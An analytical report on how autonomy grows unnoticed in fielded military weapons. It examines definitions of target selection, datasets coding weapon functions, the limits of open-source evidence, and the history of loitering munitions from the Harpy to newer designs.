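# How autonomy grows step by step in fielded military AI, and how to track it

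## What does it mean for autonomy to creep in a weapon already in service?

Autonomy creep happens when a fielded weapon, meaning one that armed forces already use in operations, comes to do more without human input through steps that nobody chose as a move to autonomy. Its maker can send it new software, its users can turn on a function it has had from the start, or its crew can start watching it less closely. After several such changes, the weapon may pick its own targets even though nobody proposed fielding an autonomous weapon.

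Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a United Nations treaty on arms with excessively injurious or indiscriminate effects. Much of the debate is about what counts as an autonomous weapon and whether states should ban such weapons. Creep adds a practical difficulty, because the weapon keeps its name and shape while the division of work between crew and software changes. Detecting that change requires a unit of analysis smaller than the whole weapon.

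### The steps of an attack

An attack with a guided weapon involves at least six tasks: navigating to the area, detecting objects there, classifying them (a tank, a lorry, a tractor), selecting one to attack, engaging it (applying force to it), and assessing the result. Engineers can automate each task separately. For example, a cruise missile finds its own way to a building that planners chose days earlier, while a camera program can outline every vehicle in view and leave the other tasks to the person at the screen. Software that detects objects in sensor data and classifies them as possible targets is called automatic target recognition. Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017) date it to the 1970s in *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

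The International Committee of the Red Cross uses the term critical functions for selecting a target and applying force to it, the tasks that matter most in law and ethics. Few people worry about a drone that finds its own way home. The US military also draws its main line at the critical functions. The Department of Defense's policy directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call this the "standard view" and find versions of it among states, campaigners and scholars. They object that it is too broad, because it doesn't require artificial intelligence and so includes missile interceptors and even landmines.

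A semi-autonomous weapon falls below that line and engages only targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The Department of Defense allows software in this category to acquire, track and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, rank the selected ones, time the shot and steer the weapon in. Software can therefore take over nearly every step of an attack without changing the weapon's category, provided that the operator still selects the targets. The category thus depends heavily on what counts as selecting.

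In an interview with Conn, *The Problem of Defining Autonomous Weapons* (2016), Heather Roff, a researcher who compiled an early dataset of weapon functions, objected that nobody really knows what "select" means in the US definition: "Is it 'detect' or 'select'?" The glossary of the directive then in force, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), defined target selection as the "determination" that a target is to be engaged, which sounds like a decision. The 2023 text replaced "determination" with "identification", which moved it closer to the ambiguity Roff had complained of. The Red Cross wording quoted by Boulanin and Verbruggen is broader still and counts searching, detecting, identifying and tracking as selecting. A program that outlines tanks on a screen is only an aid under the 2012 wording, but it performs part of a critical function under the Red Cross wording.

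Diplomats have struggled with the same verbs. The *Rolling text* (2025) of the GGE on LAWS, the CCW's expert group on lethal autonomous weapons, describes a system that can "identify, select, and engage a target". According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, the group's Chair had put "identify" back in for the 2026 session. Lundgren and Wood report that the 2026 meetings produced an agreed definition with all three verbs. Including "identify" may narrow the definition, since a weapon must now do three things without a person instead of two.

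It is also unclear how precisely a person has to select targets. The Department of Defense counts a particular formation of enemy tanks as a specific target group, but not a model of tank. According to a machine transcript from the United Nations, the Chair of the UN group took a similar view in 2026, saying that a system can still count as autonomous if people name only a class of targets and the system picks the objects within it. The hard cases lie in between. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes one in which a brigade launches a drone swarm at a particular tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. If the drones now hunt for single tanks in the area, it is unclear whether they are still attacking what the commander selected. The weapon has moved closer to counting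 as autonomous because the enemy moved, without any change to its software.

### Three ways to measure autonomy

People who call a weapon "more autonomous" may mean different things. Boulanin and Verbruggen distinguish three dimensions of autonomy, a scheme they credit to the defence analyst Paul Scharre: the relationship between human and machine, the sophistication of the machine's decision-making, and the function the machine performs.

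The human-machine relationship is often described in terms of a loop. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks unless a person stops it. Many air defence systems can work this way when missiles arrive too fast for anyone to approve each shot. With a human out of the loop, a person neither approves attacks nor stops them. Some systems move between these positions during a mission, which engineers call "sliding autonomy". The US definition of an autonomous weapon covers both on-the-loop and out-of-the-loop systems, though the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, equates it with "human out of the loop" alone.

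Officials use the vocabulary loosely. According to *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS before the 2023 revision, the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in US defence policy. Yet in a 2026 NOTUS news report, *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defence official maintains that under the directive an operator has always been in the loop. That can be true only if the loop includes whoever launches the weapon. Roff told Conn a decade earlier that people will always decide to use these systems, so talk of a human in some loop avoids the real difficulties. Counting the launch as enough also makes creep impossible by definition, because no software update could then take the human out of the loop.

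Sophistication is also a poor guide to autonomy. Experts class machines as automatic, automated or autonomous by how well they cope with uncertainty, but they disagree about the boundaries, and Boulanin and Verbruggen found the categories hard to apply. A landmine responds only to weight, yet it still "selects" its victim. At the other extreme, Britain's defence ministry in 2017 used "autonomous" only for systems that could understand "higher-level intent and direction", and said it had no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing any. Lundgren and Wood suspect that this definition, which the ministry has since softened, had a political purpose. A threshold that high would miss almost all growth in the autonomy of existing weapons.

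SIPRI recommends assessing autonomy by function, asking which tasks a machine performs and who controls each one, instead of giving the weapon one overall grade. This seems the right choice for studying creep, because it lets analysts see a change in a single task even when the weapon's label stays the same.

A list of tasks doesn't show the quality of the human's involvement. A person counts as in the loop whether they have two seconds or ten minutes to approve a strike. The term "meaningful human control" addresses this gap. It means control by a person with enough information, time and power to change the outcome of an attack. The campaign group Article 36 coined the term, and Roff and Richard Moyes listed elements such as predictable technology, accurate information for the user and a capacity for timely intervention. The wording has since changed. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth,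 Assaad and colleagues, 2026) notes that the UN group now refers to "context-appropriate human judgement and control", while the US directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment". Neither phrase sets a numerical threshold.

### Three routes of growth

Autonomy creeps most visibly when the maker adds a capability to the weapon through an update or a new module.

A weapon can also gain autonomy when its users switch on a mode it already has. Just Security describes weapons that could operate fully autonomously but that armed forces field as semi-autonomous "by doctrine and policy alone", such as the Altius, a drone from the US company Anduril. Anduril has marketed the drone with an operator "on the loop", and it can reportedly carry out the whole mission by itself, but according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, the operator still decides whether to attack.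 If that account is right, an order or a changed setting could move the human from in the loop to on the loop overnight, and an outsider inspecting the drone before and after might find no difference. What a system can do, what its users let it do and what it has demonstrably done in combat are separate facts, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others.

On the remaining route, the machine and its settings stay the same, but people supervise it less. A unit gives each operator more drones, shortens the time for approval or stops asking for a second opinion. Hepworth and colleagues list a rising ratio of robots to humans among the changes that give machines more freedom of action.

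These changes can also happen outside the weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the whole software-linked chain from sensor to strike as a weapon system. On that view, updating a targeting program at headquarters can add autonomy to a drone attack even if the drone itself is unchanged.

Autonomy creep is very different from a deployment that is decided openly. Under the 2023 directive, unless an exemption applies, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. Larger decisions can also be announced publicly. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that US defence secretary Pete Hegseth unveiled a new command for military drones in an address at a Marine Corps base on 30 September 2026. The announcement created an organisation and fielded no weapon, but it had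 a date and a responsible official. The rules can change openly too. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), the president ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year, so the 2023 definitions may not last.

Creep is growth in autonomy that nobody intended, so the size of a change does not settle whether it counts. If a ministry orders an update to make a drone autonomous, that is a decision rather than creep, however small the update. Outsiders can sometimes observe that autonomy has grown, but they usually have to infer that nobody intended it.

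### An invented example: one drone, four updates

An FPV ("first-person view") drone is a small drone that a pilot steers by watching its camera feed. Armed forces use these drones as cheap guided weapons, often flying them into the target. The pilot depends on a radio link, which makes the drone vulnerable to electronic warfare, the jamming or deceiving of radio links and satellite navigation. One response is terminal guidance, software that steers the weapon through the last part of its flight to a target that a person has marked, so it can finish an attack after the link is lost. According to Just Security, early versions of the Switchblade 600, a US loitering munition (an expendable aircraft that waits over an area and then dives into a target), could already pursue a selected target this way.

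Suppose an army buys an FPV drone whose pilot performs every step of the attack. Over the next eighteen months, the maker sends four software versions. The drone and all the figures below are invented.

| Version | What changes for the crew | Step that passes to the software | What the pilot still does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The pilot marks a vehicle and the drone steers itself over the last stretch | Engage (final steering) | Flies, finds, recognises and marks |
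| 2 | Outlines appear around objects that stand out from the background | Detect | Flies, judges what each outline contains, marks one |
| 3 | The outlines carry labels, such as "armoured vehicle" | Classify | Flies, marks one of the labelled objects |
| 4 | If the link fails before the pilot has marked anything, the drone attacks an armoured vehicle inside an area that the pilot drew before launch | Select, when the link fails | Draws the area; flies and marks while the link holds |

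Versions 1 to 3 add only functions that the US directive expressly allows in a semi-autonomous weapon. Version 4 goes beyond these, because "armoured vehicles in this area" describes a class of targets and no operator has selected any of them. Yet it hardly looks like a new kind of weapon, since the airframe, warhead and crew are the same and the steering, outlines and labels were already on board. The only new element is a rule for what the drone does when the operator loses the video feed, which the maker could truthfully describe as better performance under jamming. The Department of Defense anticipated this step in 2012, when it required that semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms not select new targets after losing communications. An official who compares version 4 only with version 3 will see a small fix, and would have to compare it with the drone the army originally bought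 to see how much control has passed from the operator to the drone.

The version number also doesn't show how often the software, rather than the pilot, chooses the target. Suppose jamming cuts the link before the pilot has marked a target in 5 of every 100 flights. If the enemy brings in more jammers and that number rises to 50, the software chooses the target in up to ten times as many attacks, even though it hasn't been updated.

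Human supervision can also decrease over the same months. Suppose the unit likes the labels in version 3 and gives each pilot four drones instead of one. A pilot who used to have a minute to study each vehicle before marking it now has about fifteen seconds if all four drones find something at once. The pilot still marks every target as long as the links hold, and the software is the same as before the switch to four drones.

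## How can outsiders measure the autonomy of weapons they cannot inspect?

As reports of AI in the war with Iran multiplied in the spring of 2026, people repeatedly asked how anyone could tell whether a military had used an AI system in an attack. Munro and Hehir (2026), in *Welcome back to The Autonomous Weapons Newsletter!*, answered that outsiders cannot fully know unless the military confirms it. Even confirmation from the manufacturer would not be enough, because the manufacturer knows what it sold but not how much autonomy the user switched on. Munro and Hehir work for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons.

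Armed forces rarely give that confirmation, so researchers work from public material. Some record what each weapon can do, function by function. Others count attacks, sales or missions, and investigators study wrecks, videos, brochures and contracts. Most of this material is about what a weapon can do, much less is about what users let it do, and very little is about what happened in a particular attack.

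### Coding weapons function by function

Roff built her dataset to address a shortage of examples. In three years of expert meetings under the CCW, according to Conn, participants typically named only two or three deployed weapons that looked autonomous, such as the Israeli Harpy, and the Red Cross asked for more data. Roff searched public sources and in 2016 had a database of 284 deployed systems. It covered weapons made by the largest manufacturers in five leading arms exporters (the United States, Russia, China, Germany and France). For each weapon, she recorded whether it had each of about 20 capabilities, such as navigation or target identification.

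The project's slides, Roff and Moyes (2017), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons, Artificial Intelligence and Meaningful Human Control*, give 15 "key variables" and 256 systems, so they probably describe an earlier stage of the work. Fourteen of the variables are yes/no questions, and fire control has a scale from 0 to 4. Roff condensed the variables into three indices, each a weighted sum with a maximum of 1.0:

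- **Self-mobility** covers movement, navigation, homing and persistence (staying in operation for a long time).
- **Self-direction** is mostly about targets: identifying them, telling them apart in images, ranking them and acquiring them.
- **Self-determination** combines the decision to engage with sharing data automatically, setting goals, changing goals and learning.

Most "smart" weapons scored high on self-mobility and self-direction, but few if any had self-determination. Roff also saw a trend towards better communications and target identification, and saw that militaries wanted to give their systems more tasks and vaguer ones. Roff may well be right, but a single round of coding is weak evidence for a trend.

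The survey's coding does not show how often crews use a function. A crew whose weapon is coded "yes" for target identification may rely on that function daily or never turn it on. Some readers nevertheless took the survey to be about use. *AI on the Battlefield* (Rosenzweig, 2016) repeated a news summary's claim that the US military more often uses AI to replace human operators than to help them, which the coding alone cannot support.

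Boulanin and Verbruggen assembled a larger dataset for SIPRI a year after Roff's, with 381 systems from 12 countries as of April 2017. Only 175 of the systems were armed, while 195 were unarmed and the status of 11 was unclear, so the total is not a count of autonomous weapons. It also includes 131 systems that were still in development. The researchers included unarmed systems partly because armies might arm them later, and they left out guided munitions, such as cruise missiles and torpedoes, because these needed a separate study. This is a large omission, since *Autonomous Weapons Are Already Here*, a Popular Science article about Roff's study, identifies homing as the earliest of the targeting technologies.

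The SIPRI figures on targeting are the most useful for studying the critical functions. At least 154 systems had some autonomy in targeting. In 50 of them the software served only as a decision aid, and 49 could engage targets without a person's direct involvement. For another 31, mostly air defence systems, the researchers could not tell whether the weapon engages by itself. The share of targeting systems that can attack on their own therefore lies between 32% (49 of 154) and 52% (80 of 154), depending on how many of those 31 can. Even the lower figure is uncertain, because Boulanin and Verbruggen concede in a footnote to the 49 that open sources did not reveal whether the recognition software was coupled to automatic fire control. The footnote would fit the 31 unclear cases better and may be misplaced, but as printed it casts doubt on the 49, the most important number in the dataset.

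Counts can also overstate autonomy by defining it too broadly. SIPRI found some autonomy in mobility in 277 of the 336 systems that can move. Most systems with "autonomous navigation" follow a list of coordinates that a person typed in, which Boulanin and Verbruggen say is arguably not true autonomy. The MQ-4C Triton, a US surveillance drone, can plan its own route within limits that an operator sets. A yes/no question about autonomous navigation would not distinguish it from a drone that flies from one typed coordinate to the next.

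Both datasets also depend on which countries the researchers chose. Roff left out Israel and South Korea, home to many of the loitering munitions and robotic sentry guns that diplomats argue about. SIPRI added both countries but not Turkey, Iran or Ukraine, which have since become among the most important producers of military drones.

A small set of case studies avoids some of these problems. Kayser (2021), in *Increasing autonomy in weapons systems*, described ten systems for the Dutch peace organisation PAX and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, including the Turkish Kargu and the Australian Drone 40. Each entry lists the system's functions alongside the maker's statements about human approval. Kayser found that most of the ten keep a person in the decision to apply force, although many could be configured to work without one. Kayser also expected autonomy to keep increasing in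 small steps rather than at a single turning point, which is close to a description of creep. But Kayser chose the systems to illustrate diversity and growing capability, so they cannot show how common that growth is.

PAX's web page for *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems* goes further and announces a new generation of weapons "being deployed". Several of the ten systems in the study did not fit that description in 2021. Russia's Marker was an experimental ground robot, the US Robotic Combat Vehicles were prototypes, and Agile Condor is a computer pod for a drone, which Kayser says is not a weapon system.

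### Coding one weapon: the Mini Harpy

Kayser's entry on the Mini Harpy is detailed enough to try out Roff's scheme. Israel Aerospace Industries unveiled this loitering munition in 2019, so it falls outside Roff's sample, but her questions still apply. It can fly for up to two hours, detects radar emissions, and carries a camera. According to the company, an operator watching the video approves the strike and can stop it until the last moment. The company also lists "fully autonomous" operation as an option. Kayser thinks this most likely means the weapon finds and attacks a target without human approval.

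| Roff's variable | Public evidence | Code | Where judgement enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobility | Flies under its own power | 1 | Hardly at all |
| Persistence | Loiters for up to 120 minutes | 1 | How many minutes are enough for a "yes"? |
| Navigation | Searches for targets up to 100 km away | 1 | Do preset waypoints count? |
| Homing | Locks on to objects that emit radar signals | 1 | Roff means following an "identified target", but who identified it? |
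| Offensive target identification | Detects radar emissions | 1 | Is detecting a signal the same as identifying a target? |
| Image discrimination | Carries a camera whose video the operator watches | 0 or 1 | Who interprets the picture, the operator or software? |
| Target ranking | No claim in Kayser's entry | 0 | Silence becomes a "no" |
| Engagement decision | Operator approves strikes; "fully autonomous" option | 0 or 1 | Which mode is the coder describing? |
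| Goal setting, goal modification, learning | No claim in Kayser's entry | 0 | Silence becomes a "no" |

Most of the uncertain codes concern targeting, and the engagement decision is the hardest to code. Roff coded capabilities, so a coder who follows that method and believes the company's web page would give the Mini Harpy a 1, whether the unit using it requires approval for every strike or for none. An equally careful coder who relied on the company's statements about operator control would enter 0.

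The index gives little weight to whether a person must approve an attack. Suppose that the five variables in self-determination have equal weight and that the Mini Harpy scores 0 on data sharing, goal setting, goal modification and learning. Its self-determination score is 0 if a person must approve the attack and 0.2 if nobody has to. A weapon that selects and attacks targets on its own would still rank near the bottom of the scale. Roff's finding that few if any weapons have self-determination is therefore compatible with the existence of many autonomous weapons in the US sense, so it is no reason for reassurance. A dataset for studying creep needs a separate column for the engagement decision.

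Yes/no codes also leave out how well a function works, so a better system and a worse one both score 1. Popular Science gives the example of the Buk, the air defence system that shot down flight MH17 over Ukraine in 2014. Its homing is good at finding aircraft but less good at telling large military transports from airliners.

### Are the datasets still up to date?

Roff's and SIPRI's data are almost a decade old, so they predate Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and the mass use of cheap drones that followed. Roff's slides are still online, but the full dataset and its codebook are hard to find. The appendix to SIPRI's report lists the air defence systems, vehicle protection systems, sentry guns and loitering weapons that could engage targets autonomously, so anyone can check or update the entries.

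Automated Decision Research, the Stop Killer Robots team that commissioned PAX's study, now runs a loose successor to it. The team monitors weapons that exist or that companies have announced, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Research and monitoring*. The most obvious candidate to replace the older datasets, though, is Autonomous Weapons Watch, a public database that the Future of Life Institute launched in March 2024. In the launch issue of their newsletter, Munro and Hehir promised to use open sources to track the "most concerning" autonomous weapons, whether used in combat, held by military units or still experimental, and to publish analyses of trends.

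Choosing the "most concerning" weapons is reasonable for an advocacy database, but it makes the database a poor measuring tool. The list may grow because there are more autonomous weapons, or because the editors have become more worried or had more time. It is also unclear what inclusion means. The Future of Life Institute's *A Diplomat's Guide to Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2024) defines autonomous weapons as systems that select targets and apply force to them without human control. Its cover shows the Seagull, an Israeli uncrewed boat, in a picture credited to the database, but Kayser describes the Seagull as navigating autonomously and "otherwise remote controlled". The cover also shows an Altius, whose operator still decides whether to attack, according to its maker's chief executive.

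The database's publishers can also get basic facts wrong. The newsletter issue that announced it attributes the Bayraktar TB2, a Turkish armed drone made by Baykar, to STM, the maker of the Kargu. The mistake is small, but a dataset that links weapons to producers depends on identifying manufacturers correctly.

A list of weapons on the market would not show how they are used. Jones (2025) writes on a Future of Life Institute website that autonomous weapons already play a significant role in current conflicts and that their use is rapidly increasing. According to Stop Killer Robots' *Frequently asked questions*, there are no verified reports yet of weapons choosing a target and attacking it without human approval, although several states deploy precursors. The two organisations want the same treaty but describe the same wars very differently. Part of the disagreement is presumably about definitions,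 but part arises because nobody outside the armed forces has the relevant data. Munro and Hehir discussed how outsiders can judge a weapon's autonomy in April 2026, but they offered only a few clues and did not mention the database.

### Counting attacks, sales and missions

Conflict-event data describe combat, but the best-known collection, ACLED (Armed Conflict Location & Event Data), had no field for autonomy in its codebook as of 2024. ACLED's staff code political violence worldwide from news and local reports, recording the date, place, type of event, parties involved and reported deaths. The codebook's "air/drone strike" category puts crewed bombers and small quadcopters together. A free-text note may name the weapon if the original report did.

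Adding a field for autonomy to ACLED's data would probably not help much. ACLED's coders depend on reporters and witnesses, who can see that a drone hit a lorry but not whether a pilot or a program chose the lorry, so nearly every entry would read "unknown". Campaigners' lists of reported uses have the same gap. Stop Killer Robots, for instance, notes that Azerbaijan reportedly used Harop loitering munitions in an attack on Nagorno-Karabakh, but not how its crews operated them.

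Researchers who study drone proliferation mostly ask which states and armed groups own drones, who supplied them and whether the drones carry weapons. SIPRI's arms transfers database, which is separate from its autonomy dataset, lists suppliers, recipients, weapon models, quantities and delivery years, but it does not measure autonomy. A researcher could add a measure based on each model's advertised functions, but it would describe the weapon only as it was when sold. This is a serious weakness for studying creep, because a later software update does not count as an arms transfer and would leave the entry unchanged.

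A large rise in the use of robots can be mistaken for a rise in their autonomy. Ukraine's ground robots completed 7,511 missions in January 2026 and 31,398 in October, according to defence ministry figures reported in *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (Farrell, 2026). The vast majority were simple logistics runs, which robots took over because Russian FPV drones had made the roads near the front too dangerous for ordinary vehicles. The figures don't show whether the robots became more autonomous, because a mission counts the same whether a soldier drives the robot by remote control or the robot finds its own way.

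The way Ukraine collects these numbers also affects them. Units log each successful mission in Delta, the military's battlefield software, and earn "e-points" that they use to buy equipment, so they have a good reason to record every success. Failed missions don't appear in the total. Part of the rise could come from more thorough logging, though Ukraine also invested heavily in ground robots, and almost every brigade now has a unit that operates them.

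Published mission totals don't show whether missions are becoming more autonomous unless the share of autonomous missions is also known. If, hypothetically, robots drove themselves in 2% of the January missions and 1% of the October ones, the number of self-driven missions would have risen from about 150 to about 314, even though the average mission became less autonomous. The same totals would also fit shares of 1% and 10%, in which case the number would have risen from about 75 to more than 3,100.

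### Wreckage, video, brochures and contracts

To study a single weapon, analysts use traces left by the weapon, its maker or its buyer. These traces are more informative than counts, but each can prove only certain things.

**Wreckage** is good evidence of hardware. An investigator who opens a downed drone can see whether it carried a camera, a radio link and a processor powerful enough to analyse images, as Ukrainian investigators have reported of some Russian models. Serial numbers and dates on components can show when a design changed. If the memory survives, it may also contain parts of the software. But a processor that could run recognition software may have been there for navigation. The Agile Condor pod, for example, gives the US Reaper drone enough computing power to identify and "nominate" targets on board, and it can also help the drone find its way by landmarks when satellite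 navigation fails. Kayser adds that the same computing power could let a Reaper engage targets autonomously, although the developers do not mention this use. An investigator could not tell from the circuit boards which of these uses the pod served. Even the complete software would show only what the drone could do, and the investigator would need a log of the flight to learn which mode the crew had chosen.

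**Combat video** can show software at work, for instance when boxes appear around vehicles or when the picture stays centred on a target despite the drone's movements. A long series of dated videos may show roughly when a unit acquired a function. Viewers cannot see the operator, however, so a box that turns red might mean that a person pressed a button or that a program crossed a threshold. Footage of terminal guidance is often missing because it takes over when the radio link fails, which also cuts off the video feed.

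Published footage is also a selective sample, because armed forces choose what to release and prefer hits to misses. War Room (2025) reports that OCHI, a Ukrainian non-profit that gathers video from more than 15,000 drone crews, had collected two million hours of footage since 2022. The public clips are a tiny part of the total, and outsiders cannot tell how they differ from the rest.

Munro and Hehir suggest looking at the scale of attacks, at swarms, and at weapons that keep working without a stable data link or satellite signal. The scale of attacks is a weak clue to autonomy. They cite a US and Israeli claim of 4,000 strikes in four days against Iran. That pace may well reflect software that proposes targets, but it could also reflect more aircraft, more bombs or months of planning. A swarm is better evidence, although Kayser found in 2021 that most swarms were remote controlled or preprogrammed.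 Operation without a link is the best of the three clues, because a weapon that changes course towards a moving vehicle without any connection must be steering itself. It may still be pursuing a target that a person marked earlier. Flying on to a fixed point without a link is even weaker evidence, because any cruise missile does that.

Brochures and company interviews are the main source for all the function datasets, and they overstate autonomy in some cases and understate it in others. Kayser warns that some companies use "autonomy" as a selling point while others stress human decisions, perhaps with the public debate in mind. The chief executive of the company behind the Drone 40 promised that it would never attack without human confirmation. According to a description Kayser quotes, the Blowfish, a Chinese armed helicopter drone, engages targets autonomously once it has received an order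 to attack. This could mean that a person approves each target or only that a person starts the mission. Brochures are therefore most useful for tracking when a company starts to claim a capability. If a company advertises a mode that was absent from last year's catalogue, either the weapon or its marketing has changed.

**Procurement papers** are stronger evidence, because a buyer who pays for a function normally wants it. Tenders and contracts can show when a military asked for something, how much it paid and sometimes how many operators it planned for. Kayser reports that each prototype of the Robotic Combat Vehicle needed two operators, one to drive and one for the weapons, and that the reported plan was for one person to control several vehicles and only give permission to engage. Evidence of a planned staffing change like this is valuable because outsiders can rarely learn of one any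 other way. But a plan can fail or change before delivery, and the military may not use a function after receiving it.

Spending totals are much less informative. The US Army's robotics budget rose from $20 million in 2014 to $379 million in 2021, according to figures Kayser cites, but that money could have paid for better engines instead of better targeting.

Creep, the growth in autonomy that nobody decided on, is also hard to find in procurement papers. A tender that asks for a weapon able to attack without approval records a decision made openly. Creep is more likely to be covered by ordinary phrases such as "software support" or "improved performance under jamming". Analysts who search contracts for the word "autonomous" will tend to find the cases that somebody had already considered.

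### Why one round of coding misses creep

Coding a weapon once cannot show whether its autonomy has grown. Comparing the existing datasets with each other cannot show a trend either. SIPRI counted 381 systems a year after Roff counted 284, but the increase is not growth, because the researchers chose different countries and different kinds of machine, and SIPRI included systems still in development. Researchers can compare weapons of one type by the year they appeared, using a source such as Bode and Watts's catalogue of loitering munitions in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, to see how newer designs differ from older ones. But this method misses changes made to a weapon after armies have bought it, because each weapon appears only once.

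If Roff had coded the invented FPV drone from the previous section when the army bought it, almost every targeting variable would have been 0. Version 1 changes homing to 1, versions 2 and 3 do the same for acquiring and identifying targets, and version 4 changes the engagement decision. A researcher would have to code every version to catch all of these changes. If they coded the drone only once, under its product name, they would record one of these states and might not know which, since the manufacturer's website may describe a newer version than the one at the front.

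Repeated coding would still miss the heavier jamming and the switch to four drones per pilot. Both reduced human control, but neither would change any of the codes. To notice them, an outsider would need to know how often the link failed and how many drones each pilot was handling, and only the unit has that information.

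## Has autonomy in loitering munitions grown steadily since the 1980s?

Companies have made loitering munitions since the 1980s, so old designs can be compared with new ones. The most detailed study of their autonomy is *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, by Ingvild Bode of the University of Southern Denmark and Tom Watts of Royal Holloway, University of London. They conclude that these weapons "clearly highlight the trend towards increasing autonomy" in targeting. Their evidence only partly supports this, because the oldest weapon they studied is more autonomous than most of the newer ones when judged by whether a person approves each target.

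### What the catalogue contains

The study is based on descriptions of 24 loitering munitions from makers in ten countries. Eight are Israeli, four are American, and the rest come from Australia, Britain, China, Poland, Russia, South Korea, Taiwan and Turkey. At least 16 states have acquired one or more of them. Watts and Bode published the descriptions separately in *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue (v.1)* (2023). They relied on open sources, starting with material from manufacturers and defence ministries and filling gaps from news reports, older catalogues and social media.

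They describe in words how each weapon flies, how it attacks and what its operator does, whereas Roff and the SIPRI researchers turned their findings into codes. The descriptions preserve contradictions that a yes/no code would hide. Elbit Systems, for instance, calls its SkyStriker "fully autonomous" and, in the same sentence, describes it as striking "operator-designated targets". But the entries are hard to tally, and readers have to decide for themselves what a sentence like Elbit's means.

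Bode and Watts sorted the weapons by main target. The catalogue contains three for attacking radars, eight for armoured vehicles, and 13 for people and unarmoured vehicles. The accompanying report gives the same totals, but its lists contain three, nine and 12 names because it puts the Polish Warmate with the anti-armour weapons. The Warmate can carry a warhead for either purpose, so both placements are defensible.

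The 24 weapons are not a representative sample, so the catalogue can show what kinds of design exist but not how common each kind is. Bode and Watts deliberately included weapons from the leading producers and some newer ones, as well as weapons that had seen combat. They also included a few that never entered service, such as Britain's cancelled Fire Shadow, and left out Iran's Shahed-136, which flies to preset coordinates and doesn't loiter.

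### From the Harpy to the Harop

Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) developed the Harpy in the 1980s and 1990s to destroy air defence radars. Before launch, the crew chooses an area and the radar frequencies to look for. The Harpy flies there and circles for up to nine hours, listening for a matching signal. If it detects one, it dives at the source without human approval, but if the radar switches off in time, it breaks off and resumes circling. It has no camera, so nobody can inspect the target. Scharre, whom Bode and Watts quote, writes that the person launching the Harpy decides to destroy any enemy radars in an area, "but the Harpy itself chooses the specific radar". That makes it an autonomous weapon under the US definition, although Bode and Watts could not establish whether armed forces have used it in this mode.

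IAI began work on a successor, the Harop, in the late 1990s and unveiled it in 2009. The Harop has a camera and a two-way data link, and IAI advertises it with a human in the loop. The operator can intervene at four points:

- before launch, by choosing the area where the weapon will circle;
- during the flight, by sending it somewhere else;
- before the attack, by looking at the video and selecting a target;
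- during the dive, by calling off the attack, after which the weapon can try again.

Autonomy fell between the Harpy and the Harop, measured by who selects the target. The Harpy itself also moved a little in this direction around 2000, when IAI developed an add-on data link that let an operator designate targets remotely, an upgrade that gave people more control over a weapon already in service.

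The new camera probably explains much of the change. Software can match a radar signal against a list of frequencies, and an air defence radar is almost certainly a military object. Software has much more difficulty telling from video whether a lorry is carrying ammunition or food, and this was especially true in the early 2000s. A weapon that could attack more kinds of target therefore needed a person to check each target visually.

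Later weapons fit this explanation, which suggests that the level of autonomy depends more on the kind of target than on the decade. According to a description that Watts and Bode quote, the Mini Harpy of 2019 can attack fully autonomously when it uses its radar seeker, but an operator guides it when it uses its camera against targets that emit no signal. If that description is right, the "fully autonomous" option that made the Mini Harpy hard to code applies only to radars. Taiwan's Chien Hsiang, a radar hunter first shown in 2017, closely resembles the Harpy, and analysts think it may also be able to attack without a human in the loop.

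The Harop may still have the older capability, however. Some analysts still describe it as homing on radars autonomously, and Bode and Watts think it may be able to attack without human assessment, even though its users operate it with a person in the loop. If so, the change from Harpy to Harop was in how people use the weapon, and its users could reverse it without new hardware.

### More kinds of target

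The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan created demand for loitering munitions that infantry and special forces could carry. From about 2010, companies developed much smaller models, many of them for attacking people. Fourteen of the 24 weapons in the catalogue can carry a fragmentation warhead for this purpose, and makers advertise 18 for use in towns and cities.

Bode and Watts describe this as a widening of target profiles. A target profile is the set of sensor features a weapon treats as a target, such as a radar frequency or the heat pattern of a tank. They argue that the change matters legally because a tank is a military object by nature, whereas a person's status depends on circumstances. A soldier who surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight is no longer a lawful target, but may look much the same to a sensor as one who is still fighting.

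The argument is sound, but the evidence for it is mostly about warheads and advertising. A fragmentation warhead makes a weapon suitable for killing people, but it isn't evidence that the software contains a profile of a person. If an operator finds a soldier on the video and marks him, the weapon may only be following a patch of the image. The range of targets loitering munitions can attack has clearly widened, but the range they can recognise by themselves may have widened much less.

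All 24 weapons in the catalogue appear to have some automated navigation, and makers widely advertise automatic tracking of a target that the operator has chosen. At least eight appear to have software that recognises targets or objects, according to their makers or other sources. Even this count is uncertain. It includes the Russian KUB, but the popular claim that the KUB recognises targets with artificial intelligence comes from a company fact sheet that does not mention the weapon, as Bode and Watts themselves found. They may have counted it because its maker says it can attack using an image as well as coordinates.

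Autonomy has therefore grown in the tasks surrounding the decision to attack, but a person again makes that decision, at least officially. The first three versions of the invented FPV drone followed a similar pattern.

### Did range and endurance grow?

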